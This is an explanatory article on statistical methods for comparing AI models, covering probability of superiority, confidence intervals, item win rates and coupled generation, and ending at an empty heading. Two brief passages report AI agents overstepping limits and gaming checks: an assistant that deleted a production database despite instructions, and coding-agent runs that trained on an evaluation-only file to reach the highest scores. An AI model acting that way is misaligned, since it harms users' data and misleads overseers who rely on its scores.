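# Probability of superiority as a way to compare AI models, and what it misses about rare catastrophic failures

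## What is compared when two AI models are tested?

People who build, buy or regulate AI models compare them by giving them the same tasks and grading the results. They usually average each model's scores and rank the model with the higher average first. Some researchers prefer to count wins, using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly drawn score from one model is higher than a randomly drawn score from another. Unlike an average, this measure ignores the size of each difference, so the two methods can rank models differently when failures are rare but severe.

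### Items, runs and scores

A benchmark is a collection of items, each a single task or question, and a run is one attempt by a model at one item. Sources use different names for these. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, calls runs "trials". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls items "instances" and runs "samples".

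Two runs of the same model on the same test item can end differently because a language model picks its words partly by chance. The differences can grow when the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line in a loop, because early steps change what comes after them. An agent also needs a harness, the program that controls what the model sees and which tools it can call. A test of agents therefore compares pairings of model and harness, and the harness can affect the results considerably. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) moved three coding agents to a larger model and found that one gained more than twice as much as the other two.

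A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, turns each run into a score. A pass/fail score has only two possible values, usually 1 and 0, while a graded score allows partial credit. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports both for the same answers to 615 questions. The graded score is the share of the grading criteria that an answer meets, and the pass/fail score is 1 only if the answer meets all of them. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria therefore gets a graded score of 0.9 and a pass/fail score of 0.

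Giving partial credit can change a score considerably. In its September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit and 41.7 without it. Strict marking is more common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3% of them relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer counts only if it equals the reference answer, while 20.9% gave partial credit for at least some answers.

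Most scales also have a lowest and a highest possible score. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, penalties can push a score below zero, but the published results clip negative scores to 0. An answer with several serious faults then gets the same published score as one that merely earned no credit.

### Score distributions

Because runs vary, a model has a score distribution on a benchmark rather than a single score. The distribution consists of the scores the model can get and the probability of each. Benchmarks rarely include enough runs of one item to show this distribution, which makes an experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka useful. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. Each finished program's score was the probability that it ranked a late flight above a punctual one, measured on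 one million flights that no agent had seen. The starting program scored 0.7148.

The two researchers ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, under fixed settings. Leaving out runs that broke the task's rules, the median pairing's scores had a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean) of 0.0107. The gap between the highest and lowest mean scores of the six pairings was smaller, at 0.0095. Chance variation between runs of one pairing therefore made more difference than the choice of pairing. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. These results come from a single task, and other tasks may well be less noisy.

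A distribution has a shape as well as a centre and a spread. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of very long engineering tasks scored from 0 to 1, Anthropic reports a mean of 0.57 for Fable 5.1, with 38% of runs above 0.8 and 5% failing outright. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had a mean of 0.48 and failed outright in 8% of runs. The outright failures are in the tail, the rare and extreme end of a distribution. A distribution also has a good tail, but "tail" below means the bad end unless stated otherwise.

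### The mean and its standard error

The mean score reduces the whole distribution of scores to one number. Evaluators usually average the runs on each item, then average across items. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate how this loses information. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on hard tasks and 80% of the time on easy ones, and three quarters of the tasks are hard. Its mean pass rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time on every task has the same mean, but a user would find the two quite different to work with.

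A mean from a finite test is also only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for language models at a time when most developers published bare averages. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and asks how far the sample mean is likely to lie from the population mean. The answer is the standard error,

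$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores across questions and $n$ is the number of questions. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the population mean in about 95 of 100 such tests. For pass/fail scores with pass rate $p$, the formula becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A pass rate of 65.5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on 5,000 questions and 3.7 points on 164.

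Repeated runs help, up to a limit. With $K$ runs at each question, the squared standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n},$$

where $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) between questions of different difficulty, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance between runs at the same question. More runs shrink only the part that comes from chance within a question. Miller works through a pass/fail test whose questions range evenly from impossible to certain. Going from one run to two cuts the squared standard error by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. After that, only more questions will do.

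Whether variation between questions should count as uncertainty depends on the purpose of the comparison. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals are larger for the population, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the population.

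On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in command-line environments, Anthropic reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, each over 15 runs per task, with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Treating the two results as independent gives the 3.5-point gap a standard error of at least 2.3 points and a 95% interval that includes zero. The reported standard error is about what the pass/fail formula gives for 990 separate questions, the total number of runs. Miller advises against pooling runs this way, because repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks. The uncertainty is probably larger than 2 points for claims about other tasks of the same sort. On a related benchmark with 70 tasks, Anthropic reports an uncertainty of 3.5 to 4.5 points and attributes most of it to differences between tasks.

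Comparing two models on the same questions can recover some precision. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. If both models tend to do badly on the same questions, much of the variation cancels. In Miller's hypothetical example with 5,000 mathematics questions, this method reduces the standard error of the gap from about 1 point to 0.7.

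Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that most papers on agents compute their score from a single run per task, and that this score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that were released without formal confidence intervals, and cites the cost of long runs as a reason. In the review of benchmarks from 2025, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, warn that a leaderboard showing only mean scores presents differences within the noise as a definite ranking.

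*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a confidence interval or standard error in its minimum requirements, and NAAIMES gives similar advice. Careful reports therefore give a mean with its standard error. But the standard error describes only how precisely the test estimates the mean. It shrinks as the test gets larger, while the spread and tail of the model's scores stay the same.

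### Severity

Severity is how much harm or loss a failure causes, measured on the same scale as the score. A catastrophic failure is one whose severity is many times the ordinary difference between two models' scores. Many benchmarks have no way to record severity or identify catastrophic failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a mean success rate treats a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files alike. They cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A pass/fail test would give that run a 0, the same score as a run that failed because of a misplaced comma.

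Rabanser and colleagues add severity by hand. A model acting as judge looks for violations of set constraints and rates each as low, medium or high severity, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This is better than ignoring severity, but the scale is also bounded, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, however much damage it did. They also keep the resulting safety score out of their overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

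A fault can even raise the score. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training the program on a file meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. The best of them reached 0.8293, against 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules. The violations harmed no one, and the extra data did improve the predictions. But anyone choosing by score alone would have picked a program from a run that broke the rules, and no way of averaging or comparing the scores could have revealed the problem. Whether a measure uses the size of a difference is therefore a separate question from whether the score reflects the severity of a failure at all.

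### Agents A and B

In an invented example, two coding agents, A and B, get a graded score from 0 to 100 on each task. Their ordinary scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean of 75 for A and 70 for B and a standard deviation of 10 for both. Values the curve would place above 100 count as 100, and values below 0 count as 0. This cut-off affects only about 0.6% of A's scores and 0.1% of B's, and lowers A's mean by about 0.02 points.

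About two thirds of A's scores lie between 65 and 85, and about two thirds of B's between 60 and 80. These ranges overlap so much that a single score from B will often be higher than one from A, even though A is better on average.

A test of moderate size would be enough to detect A's lead. Suppose each agent attempts a separate set of 100 tasks, with one run per task. Each mean then has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 point, and the gap between the means has a standard error of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points. If the observed gap is 5 points, the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 7.8. With only 16 tasks per agent, it would run from −1.9 to 11.9, and the evaluator could not say which agent was better. The interval around a 5-point gap excludes zero only with at least 31 tasks per agent.

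The example does not yet include a catastrophe. Extreme scores are rare for both models, and fewer than two in a thousand of A's scores fall below 45. The scale also limits how bad a score can get. A's lowest possible score is 75 points below its mean, a gap fifteen times its lead over B. A run gets that same score whether the agent hands in an empty file or wipes out a customer's database.

On these scores, A does better on average. Could we compare the models by counting wins instead, and if we did, which failures would we miss?

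## What is the probability of superiority, and how is it calculated?

For two models A and B, the probability of superiority of A over B is the chance that a random score from A is higher than an independently drawn score from B, plus half the chance that the two scores are equal:

$$\theta = P(A > B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A = B).$$

The probability of superiority runs from 0, where model B always wins, to 1, where model A always wins. At 0.5, the models are equally likely to win.

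Ties count as half a win so that two identical models each get 0.5. If both pass half of their runs, each beats the other in a quarter of the draws and they tie in the remaining half, so without the half credit each would get 0.25. The credit also makes the values for A over B and B over A always add up to 1. The two scores are drawn independently, so they usually come from different items. Drawing both from the same item gives a different measure, the item win rate.

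### Where the measure comes from

Mann and Whitney used the count of wins in 1947 to test whether one group tends to score higher than another. In 1971 Wolfe and Hogg proposed the probability itself as a description of how far two groups differ. McGraw and Wong called it the common-language effect size in 1992. An effect size expresses how large a difference is, rather than whether it is statistically significant. They thought people without statistical training would understand this one more easily than the others.

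Their best-known example is height. American men in their data averaged 69.7 inches and women 64.3, and the man is taller in 92% of randomly chosen pairs of a man and a woman. In *CL*, a teaching note on the measure, Wuensch (2015) is less sure that the measure is easy to understand, because people without training also have odd ideas about probabilities. Grissom, who compared medical and psychological treatments, introduced the name "probability of superiority" in 1994.

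McGraw and Wong calculated the probability of superiority from means and standard deviations, assuming normal distributions. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, proposed a version that works for any scores that can be ranked, including scores with only a few possible values. It counts wins and ties directly, without assuming a shape for the distributions. McGraw and Wong had suggested their own extensions to such data, but according to Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, a value of 0.5 in those extensions does not always mean that both sides are equally likely to win. AI test scores are rarely normal and often tied, so Vargha and Delaney's version is the useful one here.

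### Comparing every pair

Suppose agent A scores 66, 74, 79 and 88, and agent B scores 52, 63, 70, 74 and 81. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a score from A with a score from B. The table gives 1 for a win by A, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss.

| | B: 52 | B: 63 | B: 70 | B: 74 | B: 81 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 66** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **A: 74** | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3½ |
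| **A: 79** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **A: 88** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The total is 14.5, and 14.5/20 = 0.725. This is an estimate of θ from a small sample.

If B's worst score were 0 instead of 52, B's mean would drop from 68 to 57.6, but every entry in the table would stay the same and the estimate would still be 0.725. Ruscio and Gera list this insensitivity to outliers as an advantage of the measure, along with its insensitivity to unequal group sizes. It is an advantage when the outlier is a recording error, but less obviously so when the 0 represents a real failure, such as a wiped database.

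Ruscio and Gera also give a weighted version, in which each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two scores' weights. An evaluator could use it to correct for a benchmark that contains too many tasks of one kind.

### The same number in other fields

The total of 14.5 is the Mann-Whitney U statistic for agent A. Newcombe (2006) notes in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* that dividing U by the product of the two sample sizes gives the probability of superiority. Statistical software usually computes U from ranks, because comparing every pair of runs would take a million comparisons for two models with 1,000 runs each. In this example, the software would rank all nine scores together from lowest to highest and give tied scores the average of their ranks. A's scores then have ranks 3, 5.5, 7 and 9, which total 24.5. Subtracting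 the lowest total that four scores could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, gives U = 14.5.

In machine learning, the same number appears as the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. Here the classifier guesses which agent produced a score, choosing A for every score above some threshold. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the curve plots the share of A's scores above it (vertically) against the share of B's scores above it (horizontally). Each score from A moves the curve up by a quarter and each score from B moves it right by a fifth, while the tie at 74 moves it diagonally. The five strips under the curve have areas of 0.05, 0.125, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.725. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, points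 out that the table of pairs, turned by 90 degrees, has the shape of this curve.

The flight-delay experiment described earlier used this measure as its score. The starting program's score of 0.7148 was the probability of superiority of its predictions for late flights over its predictions for punctual ones.

Some researchers prefer a scale on which an even contest is 0. Cliff's delta, also known as the rank-biserial correlation, is the chance that A wins minus the chance that B wins. The chances of a win, a loss and a tie add up to 1, so

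$$2\theta - 1 = 2P(A>B) + P(A=B) - 1 = P(A>B) - P(B>A).$$

In the example, A wins 14 of the 20 pairs and loses 5, so Cliff's delta is (14 − 5)/20 = 0.45, which equals 2 × 0.725 − 1. Metsämuuronen (2025) treats Cliff's delta and Vargha and Delaney's measure as traditional estimators and adds five more in *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size*.

### Normal scores

If both score distributions are normal, the means and standard deviations are enough to calculate θ. The difference between two independent normal scores is itself normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. A wins when this difference is above zero, so

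$$\theta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation, and Φ for the normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For the heights, the standard deviations are 2.8 and 2.6 inches, the fraction is 5.4/3.82 = 1.41, and Φ(1.41) is 0.92.

The invented agents A and B from the first section have means of 75 and 70, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is 5/√200 ≈ 0.354, which gives a θ of about 0.64, so A wins about 64 of every 100 comparisons and B wins about 36. The cut-off at 100 makes no visible difference to θ.

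The formula depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread. A 5-point gap with a standard deviation of 10 gives the same θ as a half-point gap with a standard deviation of 1. If both distributions are normal, θ is above 0.5 exactly when A's mean is higher, even if the spreads differ. This isn't guaranteed for other distributions, and θ doesn't follow the median either. Oku constructs two distributions with the same median in which scores from one tend to beat scores from the other.

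Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, lists conventional labels for the measure: 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 medium and 0.71 large. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these values correspond to differences between means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, older rules of thumb from psychology. By this convention, A's lead over B is a medium effect. Some machine-learning researchers set their own threshold of 0.75.

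### Pass/fail scores

With pass/fail scores, θ and the averages contain the same information. Let A pass with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$. A wins only if it passes and B fails, and the two tie if both pass or both fail:

$$P(A>B) = p_A(1-p_B), \qquad P(A=B) = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

Adding the first to half of the second gives

$$\theta = p_A - p_A p_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2p_A p_B\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B).$$

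The terms with $p_A p_B$ cancel, leaving one half plus half the difference in pass rates. Cliff's delta is then the difference in pass rates.

The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5. If we draw one run of each at random, Fable 5.1 wins 26.6% of the time, Opus 5 wins 23.1%, and 50.3% are ties. The probability of superiority is Fable 5.1's share of wins plus half of the ties, or 0.266 + 0.503/2 = 0.5175. This equals 0.5 plus half the 3.5-point gap in pass rates, so either number can be calculated from the other.

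The two measures therefore can't rank two models differently on a pass/fail test, and switching from averages to wins does not recover the information about severity that such a test leaves out. The labels for effect sizes also look strange on this kind of data, because a "small" effect of 0.56 requires a gap of 12 percentage points between the pass rates, and a "large" one requires 42.

The identity holds only when there are two possible scores. Suppose one model always gets half credit, while another gets full credit 40% of the time and no credit otherwise. Their means are 0.5 and 0.4, so the identity would give 0.55, but the first model actually wins 60% of the time.

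### Confidence intervals

An estimate of θ needs a confidence interval, just as a mean does, but the Mann-Whitney test can't supply one. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, explain that the test's variance formula holds only if the two distributions are identical. That assumption is reasonable when testing whether there is any difference at all, but an interval has to allow for a difference. In their simulations, unequal spreads also distorted the test's false positive rate, which was too high when the less variable group had more observations and too low when it had fewer.

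Brunner and Munzel's method from 2000 drops the assumption. For each of A's scores, work out the share of B's scores that it beats, with ties counting half. For each of B's scores, work out the share of A's scores that beat it. Both sets of shares have θ's estimate as their mean. The squared standard error is

$$s^2 = \frac{v_A}{n_A} + \frac{v_B}{n_B},$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the sample variances of the two sets of shares, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of scores. Oku shows that this formula follows from treating each score's influence on the estimate as additive.

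In the example with nine scores, A's shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, with a variance of 0.0625. B's are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.25, with a variance of about 0.097. The standard error is 0.187. For samples this small, the method uses a t-distribution, which has wider tails than the normal, and the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 1.17. The upper end is impossible because a probability can't be above 1. A common remedy is to calculate the interval for the log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert the ends back, which gives 0.30 to 0.94. Either way, nine scores provide almost no evidence about which agent is better. Oku repeats a recommendation to use a permutation test when either group has fewer than about ten scores. This test repeatedly shuffles the scores between the two groups. A newer method, the C² test, corrects a bias in the variance formula and is more accurate once both groups have at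 least 15 scores.

With 100 scores from each of the invented agents with means of 75 and 70, the standard error of θ would be about 0.039. An estimate of 0.64 would have an interval from about 0.56 to 0.71, which runs from a "small" effect to a "large" one. With 16 scores each, the interval would include 0.5. Detecting A's lead with θ takes about as many scores as detecting it by comparing means.

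The bootstrap is a more general method. It draws a new sample from each list of scores, with replacement, recalculates θ, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Based on Ruscio and Mullen's comparison of twelve methods, Ruscio and Gera recommend a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew. Such intervals can be lopsided, as they should be when θ is far from 0.5. In one of Ruscio and Gera's examples, from a survey with 516 respondents, the estimate was 0.82 and the interval ran from 0.779 to 0.853.

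Both methods treat the scores in each list as independent, so with several runs per item a bootstrap should resample whole items.

### Small samples and evalstats

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. The advice comes from simulations that Arawjo ran to choose the default methods for evalstats, an open-source Python package for analysing AI evaluations. In each simulation the true answer was known, so Arawjo could count how often a nominal 95% interval contained it. These are some of the results for the difference between two models' means on the same items:

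| Scores | Method | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, synthetic | Simple bootstrap | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| | BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% |
| | Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Pass/fail, real benchmarks | Simple bootstrap | 83.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| | BCa bootstrap | 78.2% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| | Bonett-Price | 98.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Graded, synthetic | Simple bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
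| | BCa bootstrap | 91.1% | 94.0% | 94.5% |

Bonett-Price is an adjusted formula for the difference between two pass rates, and evalstats uses it by default for pass/fail scores. The bootstrap does badly on these scores because it only resamples the observed results. If two models differ on none of 15 items, they also differ on none in every resample, so the interval has zero width. The synthetic data was designed to include many lopsided cases like this, which is probably why the figures for real benchmarks are better. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

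Arawjo did not test intervals for the probability of superiority and leaves win rates to future work. The findings still apply to pass/fail scores, because θ is then a half plus half the difference in pass rates. An evaluator can take an interval for the difference, halve both endpoints and add 0.5. The 3.5-point gap on Terminal-Bench has a standard error of at least 2.3 points and an interval from about −1 to 8 points, which becomes 0.495 to 0.54 for θ.

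They don't carry over directly to graded scores, but there is some evidence about θ itself. *Inference for the Mann-Whitney Effect for Right-Censored and Tied Data* (2016) reports simulations in which 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 93.5 to 93.9% of the time in one set-up, slightly less often than they should, while permutation intervals were very accurate. Ruscio and Gera's recommendation therefore seems reasonable for moderate-sized samples of graded scores but poor for small pass/fail tests.

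Even a correctly calculated interval can be misleading if the scores are biased. Many AI tests use another language model as the grader, and Arawjo shows how this can lead to false findings, using 860 student essays on four topics. Six models graded the essays, and their average grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 120. Mann-Whitney tests on the models' grades found significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics, but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics. The models had graded one topic too generously and another slightly too harshly. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random subset, estimating the model grader's bias from it, and including the uncertainty of that estimate in the result. The corrected Mann-Whitney test in evalstats does this for the probability of superiority. When it was applied to the essays,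 the differences between topics were no longer significant.

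## Does it matter whether the two scores come from the same test item?

Two models can have exactly the same set of scores on a benchmark even though one beats the other on most items. Suppose models A and B get these scores on three items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **A − B** | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

A wins two of the three items, so its item win rate, the probability that it wins when both scores come from the same item, is 2/3. But the probability of superiority compares each of A's scores with all three of B's. Of those nine pairs, A wins three, loses three and ties three, so its probability of superiority is 0.5. The two models' mean scores are also equal.

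The difference between θ and the item win rate can be larger when there are more items. Suppose B scores 1 on the first item, 2 on the second, and so on up to n on the last. A scores one point more than B on every item except the last, where it scores 1. Both models then have the scores 1 to n, so their means are still equal and θ is still 0.5, but A wins n − 1 of the n items. With 100 items, A wins 99 by one point each and loses the other by 99 points. If A scored 0 instead of 1 on the last item, its mean would be slightly below B's and θ would be slightly below 0.5, but its item win rate would still be 0.99.

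### Three kinds of draw

"Win probability" can refer to at least three quantities, depending on what varies from one draw to the next.

The probability of superiority is the chance that model A scores higher than model B when each model's test item is drawn independently at random. It depends only on the two score distributions, so an evaluator can estimate it even if the models never attempted the same items.

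The item win rate is more relevant to a user who wants to know which model is likely to do a given task better. When each model has several runs per item, the evaluator compares every run of A with every run of B on that item, counts each tie as half a win, and averages the results across items.

A developer may instead want to compare two training methods. Retraining a model from a different random starting point produces a somewhat different model, with a different mean score on the benchmark. The third win probability is the chance that a new training run with one method produces a higher-scoring model than a new training run with the other. It helps the developer decide how to build the next model, but is of little use for choosing between two finished ones.

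The same lead can look very different on these three measures. The invented agents from the first section have means of 75 and 70 and a standard deviation of 10, which gives a θ of 0.64. Suppose they tend to find the same items hard, so that their scores have a correlation ρ of 0.8 across items. If the difference between their scores on an item is normally distributed, the item win rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{40}}\right)\approx 0.79.$$

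Suppose also that 75 and 70 are the typical results of two training methods, and that the mean score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| What varies between draws | A's win probability |
|---|---|
| Items, independently for each agent | 0.64 |
| Items, the same for both agents | 0.79 |
| Training runs, each scored by its benchmark mean | 0.96 |

The lead is 5 points in every row. Using the same item for both agents removes much of the variation in difficulty, and averaging over a whole benchmark removes nearly all of it. A claim that one model "wins 79% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains how they made the comparisons.

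### Why the average does not depend on the pairing

Take any way of pairing A's n scores with B's, and let π(i) be the item whose B score goes with A's score on item i. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\right)=\bar a-\bar b.$$

Reordering B's scores changes the individual differences but not their mean, because each score still enters the sum exactly once. Reordering can change the win count, though, because that count uses only the sign of each difference, and the number of positive differences can change.

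Pairing still affects how precisely a test estimates the mean difference, as in Miller's example with 5,000 mathematics questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to more than two models. It uses six models' scores on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Claims that one model outranked another held up only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Six models make fifteen pairs, so one pair may well look different by chance.

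Pairing affects how precisely we estimate an average, but for a win probability it changes the quantity we are estimating. Collecting more data won't remove any difference between θ and the item win rate.

Pass/fail scores are an exception. If ties count as half, A's credit for a comparison is ½ + ½(a − b), which is linear in the two scores, so the item win rate equals θ.

Without half credit for ties, pairing matters even for two fair coins, as Even and Josse (2025) show in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*. If heads beats tails, the first coin wins a quarter of the time when the coins land independently and never when they always match.

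### Hand's paradox

Statisticians who study medical trials have worried about the choice of pairing since at least 1992, when David Hand showed that it could reverse a conclusion. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) considers a doctor who wants to know whether a future patient is more likely to do better on treatment A or treatment B. Most trials give the two treatments to separate groups, and the usual rank test, Wilcoxon's version of the Mann-Whitney test, then compares random members of the two groups. A can win this comparison more than half the time even if it is the better treatment for fewer than half of patients, which is now known as Hand's paradox.

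Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020), in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, illustrate it with a set of outcomes where lower is better. Without the new treatment, a third of patients score 2, a third score 4 and a third score 6. With it, the scores are 1, 3 and 5, again in equal shares. A random treated patient does worse than a random untreated one a third of the time. But the share of patients harmed by the treatment could be any of these:

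- None, if everyone improves by one point.
- A third, if a patient's score with the treatment is unrelated to their score without it.
- Two thirds, if those who would have scored 2 and 4 get 3 and 5, and those who would have scored 6 get 1.

The average improvement is one point in all three cases. A trial with two separate groups couldn't distinguish between them.

The paper was a reply to Demidenko, who had described the win probability from independent draws as the proportion of patients who get worse after treatment. In his example, people given a weight-loss drug weighed one pound less on average than people given a placebo, and a random person on the drug was heavier than a random person on the placebo 48.6% of the time. Greenland and colleagues point out that if the drug took one pound off everyone, it would have made nobody worse.

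The paradox can occur even when both sets of scores are normal with the same spread, as long as their means are less than 1.35 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to a θ between 0.17 and 0.83. Greenland and colleagues take this range from Fay and others (2018). The invented agents' means are only half a standard deviation apart. In general, the smallest share of items that the better agent could win is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the gap in standard deviations. For these agents it is about 0.20. In that case, A would lose four items in five by tiny margins and win the rest by about 25 points. Real agents may never come close to this limiting case, but we can't rule it out from the two score distributions alone.

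*Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), on trials where some patients die before the end, notes that the two probabilities are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as that the treatment changes every patient's outcome by the same amount. The paper prefers the within-patient version for its clearer causal meaning, but a patient can rarely take both treatments under identical conditions. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) calls the within-patient probability an ideal that one cannot hope to estimate for most comparisons of two groups.

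As a compromise, Even and Josse suggest comparing treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics. People who test AI models are in a better position, because they can give the same item to both models and run each as many times as their budget allows. The item win rate is Even and Josse's measure with the item in place of the patient's characteristics. When both models have run on the same items, there is little reason to use θ instead of the item win rate to judge which model will more often do better on a given task.

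That doesn't make the item win rate a better guide to severe failures. In another of Even and Josse's examples, a treatment helps most patients a little. The rest, a share α, would have had the best outcomes without it but have the worst with it. The win probability is 1 − α within patients and (1 − α)² with independent draws. If α is 0.4, these are 0.6 and 0.36, so with independent draws the treatment looks worse than no treatment, although it helps most patients. A very bad outcome loses to nearly everything in the other group, so θ is somewhat sensitive to how bad it is, but once an outcome is the worst of all, making it even worse doesn't change θ. If α is 0.01, the two probabilities are 0.99 and about 0.98, and neither gives much sign of a problem.

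### Sharing the randomness as well as the item

Even on a single item, runs can be paired in different ways. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token (a word or part of a word), and normally each run gets its own. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) analyzes coupled generation, in which two models receive the same random numbers. This doesn't change the difference between their mean scores, but it can change their win rates, even with an unlimited number of runs.

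The three-item example shows why if we replace its three items with three equally likely settings of the random numbers on one item. A's win probability is 2/3 when both models get the same setting, but 1/2 when each model's setting is drawn independently.

Coupling can also change a ranking of three models by their average win rate against the others. This example depends on the paper's win rate giving no credit for ties. On an invented pass/fail item, models X and Y each pass 52% of the time and Z passes 50%. X and Y are near copies of each other, so with shared random numbers they always pass or fail together. Z happens to get the opposite result on nearly every setting of those numbers.

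| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random numbers | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.240 |
| Shared random numbers | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.480 |
| Either way, ties counted as half | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.490 |

With shared random numbers, X and Y never beat each other, which lowers their averages, and Z ranks first despite having the lowest pass rate. Counting ties as half removes the reversal here, but it would not always do so for graded scores, as the three-setting example shows.

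The measured effects are much smaller. In one experiment, a strong language model judged answers from several Qwen models to 500 questions from real chat logs, with ten random seeds per question. With separate random numbers, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of it compressed to 8 bits tied for second place, with average win rates of 0.328 and 0.326. The compressed version moved ahead, 0.321 to 0.315, when the models shared random numbers. First and last place stayed the same. Separate random numbers seem more natural for choosing a model to use, because two models in ordinary use don't share them. Sharing is more useful for estimating a mean difference, where it can reduce noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

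### Gains and losses behind a small average change

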